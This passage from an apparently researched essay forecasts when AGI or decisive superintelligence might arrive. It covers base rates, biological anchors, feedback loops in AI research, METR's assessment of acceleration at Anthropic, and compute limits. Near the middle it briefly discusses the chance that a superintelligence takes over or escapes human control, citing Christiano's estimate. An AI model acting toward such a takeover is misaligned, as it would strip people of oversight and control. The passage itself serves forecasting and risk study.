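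The starting date is also debatable. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and counting from 5000 BC would add almost 7,000 years of failure. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that period. When Davidson weighted the earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, they counted for only as much as about 140 to 220 modern years.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AGI will transform society are partly about AI but mostly about the history of technology. One of their examples is the historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s generalised from the doubling of coal output to a law of accelerating progress. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Choosing a reference class for AGI requires a similar judgement about which past pattern will continue.

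### Counting effort instead of years

Counting each calendar year as one trial gives 1957, when very few people worked on AI, the same weight as 2026. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total AI research done so far. American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3 percent a year and the number of AI papers by 11.4 percent, so a year of AI research contained about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

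Suppose that each year from 2027 to 2050 contains as much progress as three earlier years, so m is 72 instead of 24. The probability of AGI by 2050 then rises from 6 to 16 percent if the first-year chance is 1/300, and from 25 to 50 percent if it is 1/2.

Davidson's last version counted 1 percent increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. His estimates for AGI by 2036, assuming none by the end of 2020, were:

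| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He weighted the three versions equally and assigned an initial 10 percent chance to AGI being impossible. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8 percent by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent).

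The method's greatest weakness is that it doesn't account for how close researchers have come to AGI. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by the end of 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 percent. Between 2020 and 2025, AI went from GPT-3 to agents that can write working software, but in the formula those years count only as failures. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on LessWrong objected more fundamentally that AGI never had a clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate. Davidson partly avoided this problem by choosing the chance of success over fifty or a hundred years, but that figure is still a guess.

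### Biological anchors

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague, estimated when a developer could afford to train a single model whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. She used the human brain as evidence of how much computing power might be enough. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were still very much in flux.

Her first step was to estimate how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. (Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³.) She used several comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists them:

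| Anchor | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain growing up, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| The same, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| The same, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
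| More than any of these suggest | | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from the brain's speed. One estimate that both Open Philanthropy researchers used is 10¹⁵ operations a second, at least 100,000 times lower than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. Cotra's final figure was much higher, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

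For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra imagined an artificial network that does as much computation as a brain and estimated how much data it would need. The amount depends on the "horizon", or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. Her short horizons ran from a second to about 17 minutes, the medium ones to about 12 days, and the long ones to about 32 years. She considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

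Cotra then estimated when the training would become affordable. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output. If the halving time for algorithms is two and a half years, the combined rates multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year. The medium-horizon anchor is 10¹¹ times GPT-3's training computation. At that rate, developers would reach it about 28 years after GPT-3, or around 2048.

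Cotra's full calculation, which also included limits on each trend, gave about an 8 percent chance by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

### Why the date moved

Two years later, Cotra's median was 2040, mainly because she now thought less capable AI might be enough. AI that could automate most AI research could quickly produce the AI that automates the rest of science. In 2023, Davidson extended the model to include AI's contribution to research and got a median of 2043.

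The larger error was in the growth rate of effective compute. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that it grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 rerun of Davidson's model, reports an assumed rate of about 2.5-fold and a measured rate of 12-fold. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor less than eleven years after GPT-3, in about 2031 instead of 2048.

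Cotra had been fairly accurate about spending and chip prices, but algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year rather than the roughly 30 percent she had expected. She had relied mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition program had fallen 44-fold in seven years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot work directly towards a target that nobody has reached. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like matching the 2012 program. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

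The anchors drew more criticism. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman mainly objected to the report's ecumenical approach. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* points out that nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of the evolution anchor, and argues that averaging helps only if the separate estimates have some connection to reality. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so that keeping only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This does not show that the brain is the right comparison, but the choice of comparison matters less than it might seem, because a thousandfold error in the computation required moves the date by about eight years at the growth rate Cotra expected and only three at the rate that occurred.

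Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that researchers would look for a more efficient route if the existing one would take until the 2050s. No wholly new approach has replaced deep learning, but he was right that the date was too late. His critics and supporters still disagree about models that do more computation while answering a question, a method that helped AI improve quickly after 2024. Cotra's model counted only the computation used in training. Another critic, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, identified a simpler fault in the model, which treated important growth rates as fixed instead of uncertain. As a result, it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

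Even with the corrected growth rate, the model gives only the date when training becomes affordable, and developers might still not know how to train such a system by then. The most aggressive scenario in *Takeoff speeds update* had AI automating the whole economy in 2026, which has not happened. Its central scenario puts full automation in 2027 or 2028.

### What these methods add in 2026

Direct measurements of AI systems are now a better guide to the next few years than comparisons with worms or the age of the field. The AI Futures Project has kept the useful part of Cotra's approach, which is projecting effective compute. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that its model estimates how much compute a fully automated programmer would need from METR's time horizons instead of from brains. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power are informative about the future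 because they follow from the economics of hardware and large investments. They also want independent researchers to look for ways these models fail, as they would with climate models, because there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check them against.

Base rates are still useful as a starting point. Suppose that the current evidence, such as AI's mathematical proofs and day-long software tasks, is ten times as likely if AGI is coming by 2050 as if it is not. Bayes' rule then multiplies the starting odds by ten. A forecaster who started at 6 percent (odds of 6 to 94) should move to 39 percent, and one who started at 25 percent should move to 77 percent. The factor of ten is invented, but the example shows how two people can agree about today's AI and still disagree widely about 2050. If rapid growth in computing power has already raised a forecaster's starting figure, it should not be counted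 again as new evidence.

These estimates are all for AGI or transformative AI, so a forecaster still has to multiply them by the chances of the later steps. With the invented figures of 65 percent for superintelligence and 65 percent for decisiveness, the 6 and 25 percent from counting years fall to about 3 and 11 percent, and Cotra's original 47 percent falls to about 20 percent.

Forecasters cannot estimate the chance that a superintelligence would be decisive from a similar count of failures, because there is no long record of superintelligences that could have taken control but did not. The American atomic monopoly was a great technological lead that did not last, while the lead humans gained over other animals has lasted. Forecasters cannot infer from two such different cases whether the chance is closer to 10 percent or 90 percent.

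## Could AI research done by AI bring superintelligence well before 2050?

Researchers improved AI algorithms much faster than Cotra expected in 2020, and AI now does a growing share of that research. If each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, superintelligence could arrive decades before 2050. But progress will slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them.

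### A loop with diminishing returns

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain why it might not. They start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which in one common form is

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

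Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. R is research effort, and dA/dt is how fast efficiency improves. The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up when research effort increases, and it is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

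The returns parameter is r = λ/β, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-larger research effort. AI could supply that growing effort itself. Suppose AI does all the research and a doubling of efficiency is worth a doubling of effort. R then grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The rate rises as A grows if r is above one, and falls if r is below one. In this table λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year:

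| r | Months for each successive doubling | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 4 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2, 24 | 7.3 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 | 31 years |

If r stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so growth would have to hit some physical limit before then. If r were 0.5, five doublings starting now would last until 2057. Early measurements of AI progress could easily fail to distinguish an r slightly above one from an r slightly below it, because the second doubling takes 10.7 months if r is 1.2 and 14.3 months if it is 0.8.

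### Chips for experiments

Researchers also need computing power to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

With a fixed stock of chips, ten times as much research labour therefore makes software progress only about 3.5 times faster, and AI that doubles research labour raises total research effort by only 46 percent. For progress to accelerate, r would have to be above about 1.8 instead of 1.

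The real limit could be looser or tighter. Greenblatt's formula assumes that extra labour always helps, even when chips are very scarce. If every useful experiment needs a certain number of chips, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two different equations fitted to the data gave conflicting answers.

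An acceleration may also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training a model requires two procedures that each account for half the cost. If AI makes one a hundred times cheaper and cannot improve the other, the total cost falls by just under half, and further improvements to the first procedure can barely lower it. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

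### How strong is the loop now?

Economists can estimate r by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. Staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year. If total research effort triples each year, a threefold efficiency gain gives r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1, and a tenfold gain gives r = ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1. Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress alone therefore leaves open anything from steady exponential growth to rapid acceleration.

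AI doesn't yet do all the research, so today's feedback loop is weaker than r implies. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15 percent, so that doubling efficiency nearly doubled research productivity. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, about 60 percent of what is needed.

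That calculation dates from September, and its authors believe the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because they do not find the evidence for any proposed bottleneck overwhelming.

The weakest input is the estimate of how much AI helps researchers. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), respondents said AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. The two figures can differ because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

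A randomised test doesn't rely on people's own estimates of their speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, as assigned by METR. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence that newer models help more, but it concerns a single task with a clear score, and it compares two models rather than AI with no AI.

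### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built a detailed simulation of the loop called the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It has three stages, and the forecasters run it many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

In the first stage, AI becomes an "automated coder" that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The original version of the model extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached a length the forecasters judged sufficient. It then adjusted the date for possible shortages of chips, money and staff, for the help AI already gives, and for the chance that longer tasks become easier to master as AI improves.

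By August 2026 the group preferred to project how much AI speeds up coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's estimates that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If coding was already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported in April, the same method gives September 2027. If it was only 10 percent faster, which is within the range METR found in its study, the date is October 2029. METR thought its study understated the gain, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

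The second stage automates research taste, the ability to choose good research directions, pick experiments and learn from their results. It ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. How long this stage lasts depends on how good AI's taste already is when it can do all the coding, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of chips for experiments slows a company with unlimited programmers.

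In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The next major milestone is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence comes later, when the gap between AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. In some simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence takes months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only after more chips become available. The fastest simulations usually include a "taste-only singularity", in which better research taste alone makes each doubling of ability quicker than the last.

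The measured inputs are time horizons, past growth in computing power and company revenue. Coding speed-ups are partly measured, though the surveys and METR's study disagree widely. The forecasters have to judge how large a speed-up amounts to full automation, how good AI's research taste is, and how quickly it will improve. They describe the conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough, so the model could be right about automated AI research and still give the wrong date for TED-AI, which would excel at work such as law, surgery planning or diplomacy.

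The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025 Eli Lifland set his median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. But he raised from 43 to 60 percent the chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within three years, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production.

Even people who share a model can differ widely about how late an automated coder might arrive. In August, Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, and he was 90 percent sure of one by April 2030. Brendan Halstead's corresponding dates were January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. They made all these forecasts on the assumption that companies would go as fast as technology allowed.

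### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, the group changed its forecasts because of METR's investigation at Anthropic. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw the scores of unreleased models but did not ask to try the models. METR accepts no payment for such work and is funded by donations (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), though Anthropic supplied free AI usage.

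The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

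METR also drew on other evidence for its overall judgement that progress had roughly doubled, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with that judgement. METR says many of the findings Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The result does not seem to reflect what METR hoped or expected to find. Mowshowitz reports that its staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

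METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, the average staff estimate was that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

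AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

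Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by roughly the square of that speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour would have to increase 4 to 9 times. Faster progress over a year also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the required increase rises to perhaps 10 times. That is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls, although Cotra took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She warns that if the acceleration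 compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### The forecasts that followed

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone (80 percent of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). In August, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI by the end of that year. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

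| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

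The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, since the methods depend heavily on the same METR report and on Anthropic's statements about itself. The February date comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's figure, and some of those may match it for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates moved later. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and said that the post might contain errors.

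The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view through different reasoning. He used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could come in 2027. Such AI would be closer to TED-AI than to superintelligence in the stricter sense.

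Patel's argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from failing high-school competition problems to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less because AI companies mostly want to know which training method works best, while mathematicians want to understand why something is true. A machine that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

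Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers published in 2017. Others had already worked on attention, its central technique, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel also cites evidence that AI companies are relying on their own tools much more. Between early summer and late August, the heaviest tenth of AI agent users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth a day each to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research and development work by August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

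The comparison with mathematics is persuasive about finding ideas, but less so about testing them. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while a company may need weeks of computing time to find out whether a new training method works at full scale. AI can reduce the number of bad experiments, but choosing better ones requires research taste, which nobody has measured well.

Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an even nearer-term forecast in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) on 16 November. Speaking for himself, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about one in three if development continues on its current course without slowing. He meant systems that humans would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. In the introduction, Patel describes them as powerful enough to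 overthrow the government.

Unlike the forecast of one in three by 2050, Christiano's covers one year instead of 24 and assumes that nobody slows down. One in three by 2050 corresponds to a constant chance of about 1.7 percent a year, so his figure is about twenty times higher. If his one-in-three chance applied every year, superintelligence by 2050 would be more than 99.9 percent likely. Christiano did not say that it would apply every year, and the chance could fall sharply if the present acceleration ran into an obstacle. But anyone who accepts his figure for the next year and also gives only one in three by 2050 must think that a superintelligence might not settle the future, that a slowdown is likely, or that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in the other 23 years if it does not arrive in the first.

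He put the risk that AI takes over within a year much lower, nearer 10 percent than 1 percent. A superintelligence might not try to take over, and developers might slow down before they build one.

### Tadepalli's reply

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but then became less comfortable with his own conclusions. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's evidence supports only part of the AI Futures Project's forecast. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research, but not whether a superhuman AI researcher could go on to outperform experts in every other field. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept the first claim but doubt the second, because AI may need data from hospitals, courts and factories that it can't produce in a data centre.

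Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow abilities can accelerate while broad ones lag, because only the narrow ones feed back into better algorithms. METR's own result concerns well-specified tasks, and in November its staff found AI's designs for new evaluations useless. Tadepalli's objection is therefore strong against a 35 to 65 percent chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. It is weaker against SAR in 2027, and broad abilities would still have 23 years to catch up by 2050.

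He also doubts that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experimental compute. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a good reason to give them more chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model, if Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its past trend implied, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times the usual amount. Tadepalli's later calculation, which assumes that Anthropic increased experimental compute in proportion to AI's help, puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

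Extra chips could explain the whole acceleration only if there were a great many of them. Doubling experimental compute makes software progress about 37 percent faster (2^0.45), which speeds up overall progress by about 24 percent if software accounts for about two-thirds of it. On the same assumptions, doubling the overall pace through experimental compute alone would take roughly eight times the usual amount. The effects of extra chips and AI are also hard to separate, since a company may buy more chips because AI has made its researchers faster. The distinction matters for forecasts because an acceleration that depends on ever more chips will slow when a company can no longer get them.

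Tadepalli's third argument is about what the reported speed-ups would mean in practice. If AI made researchers seven times faster, Greenblatt's formula implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91 percent of its experimental compute to giving up its AI. A similar calculation implies that it should also prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. He estimates that when OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. That corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, and to overall progress 10 to 12 percent faster.

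This is a good reason to distrust the Slack polls, but the OpenAI figure is probably too low for the full effect of AI. It leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and OpenAI may use AI less effectively than Anthropic does. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up to be higher than the survey implies. He adds that Google DeepMind's public models have recently caught up even though its internal models seemed weaker, which would be surprising if a company's own AI already determined how fast it could progress.

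### What would this mean for 2050?

If the November forecasts are right, superintelligence by 2050 is very likely unless people deliberately slow its development. Suppose TED-AI has a 35 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and, failing that, an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2050. The total chance is then 87 percent. If the chance by the end of 2027 is 65 percent instead, the total is 93 percent. If TED-AI then leads to superintelligence by 2050 in 90 percent of cases, and superintelligence settles the future in 65 percent of those, the chance of decisive superintelligence is 51 percent on the lower estimate and 54 percent on the higher one. The 80 and 90 percent figures, and the 65 percent chance that superintelligence settles the future, are invented for illustration.

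The 30-point disagreement about 2027 therefore shrinks to about three points by 2050. Most people who doubt that TED-AI is a year away still think it could arrive in the following two decades. Someone who accepts these dates and still gives decisive superintelligence a one-in-three chance by 2050 must either put the chance that a superintelligence would be decisive at about 40 percent or expect a slowdown that lasts beyond 2050.

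A forecaster can give the November forecasts partial weight. If other evidence suggests a 20 percent chance of decisive superintelligence by 2050 and the fast view suggests 53 percent, giving the fast view a weight of 40 percent produces a forecast of about 33 percent. Whether TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 will be a useful test. If the chance of that is 50 percent on the fast view and 2 percent on the slower view, the weight on the fast view should fall from 40 to about 25 percent if TED-AI has not arrived by then, and the forecast for 2050 should fall from 33 to about 26 percent.

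## What could prevent or delay decisive superintelligence until after 2050?

If a forecaster expects superintelligence in 2030, it could arrive twenty years late and still exist by 2050. An obstacle therefore changes the long-range forecast much only if it lasts a very long time or makes superintelligence less likely to settle the future once it exists. The main obstacles affect different stages, which are the arrival of AGI, the progress from AGI to superintelligence, and whether superintelligence is decisive.

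### Chips, energy and money

The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade. Genewein and colleagues point out that continuing this growth takes ever more investment, chips, electricity and rare earths, and that the investment makes sense only if AI earns enough to repay it. Growth is also limited because chips in very large systems spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. If growth slows, both AGI and superintelligence should arrive later.

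In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how much slower growth in computing power would delay AI progress. METR's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that AI agents complete half the time, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the computing power used for AI research and training also grew at a steady rate. The paper assumes that better algorithms come mainly from experiments, which also need computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's own spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that agents would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation suggests. They would reach 80 percent reliability on those tasks seven years later than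 the extrapolation suggests.

As a partial test, they compared smaller and larger versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Time horizons rose fairly regularly with training compute but levelled off somewhat among the largest models. They do not consider this evidence decisive.

The same rule can be used to estimate how much growth in computing power would have to slow to delay a milestone beyond 2050. Suppose agents now succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and the milestone is to do the same for tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The time horizon would have to double seven times, which would take about four years at the 2019–2025 rate. If companies stopped increasing their spending and the computing power that a dollar buys grew only 1.5 times a year, computing power would double every 20 months instead of every six. The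 time horizon would then double every two years, and agents would reach the milestone around the end of 2040. To delay it beyond 2050, computing power would have to double about once every three years. A superintelligence would need to do far more than a year-long software task, so a permanent spending freeze could well delay superintelligence until after 2050 even if it did not delay AGI that long.

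This calculation leaves out the possibility that AI improves algorithms without extra chips, a limitation Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge in their model. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives about a 50 percent chance that this software feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, if nobody acts to slow it. The essay also describes two loops that would ease the chip shortage, in which AI could design better chips and AI and robots could build more.

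Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without more investment, the computing cost of running a given AI workload would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Limits on chips and money are therefore a good reason to move a forecast of AGI from about 2030 to the later 2030s, but a weak reason to move it past 2050.

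### Ideas that get harder to find

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks AI will not speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of that research. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. According to Smith's summary, Naam argues that AI can still automate only short pieces of AI research, that each gain in ability should speed up research by less than the one before, and that faster progress will require exponentially more chips and money. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration when he wrote in September.

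METR's November assessment of Anthropic weakens the last of these points. The estimate of loop strength is also disputed. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues published the same month as Naam's essay, the loop already has about 60 percent of the strength it needs, so it would have to become only 1.7 times as strong. Naam says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data.

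A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. In a simple model, a loop with a fraction s of the strength it needs to sustain itself multiplies the growth that people, money and chips would produce alone by 1/(1 − s). Naam's estimate implies that s is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI makes progress 11 to 25 percent faster. If s is 0.6, progress is 2.5 times as fast. Neither speedup is an explosion, but the difference between them would become very large over 24 years.

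Smith also reports a more recent analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could greatly increase the supply of researchers. By one estimate, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, whereas a company with AI systems capable of doing research could run twenty times as many copies within hours by moving chips from other work. The extra copies would still have to wait for experiments, so this answers only part of the objection.

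Naam's argument mainly lowers the chance that superintelligence follows AGI within a few years. It lowers the chance of superintelligence by 2050 much less, because he expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. Smith wrote in his introduction to Naam's essay that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion in 2027.

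### Skills that are hard to test

Like Tadepalli, Arvind Narayanan thinks that AI could automate AI research and still lack important abilities. He argued this in a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, none of which guarantees another. AI does best at tasks whose results a computer can check, and researchers have no clear test for creativity, so self-improving AI might become much faster and more efficient without becoming more creative.

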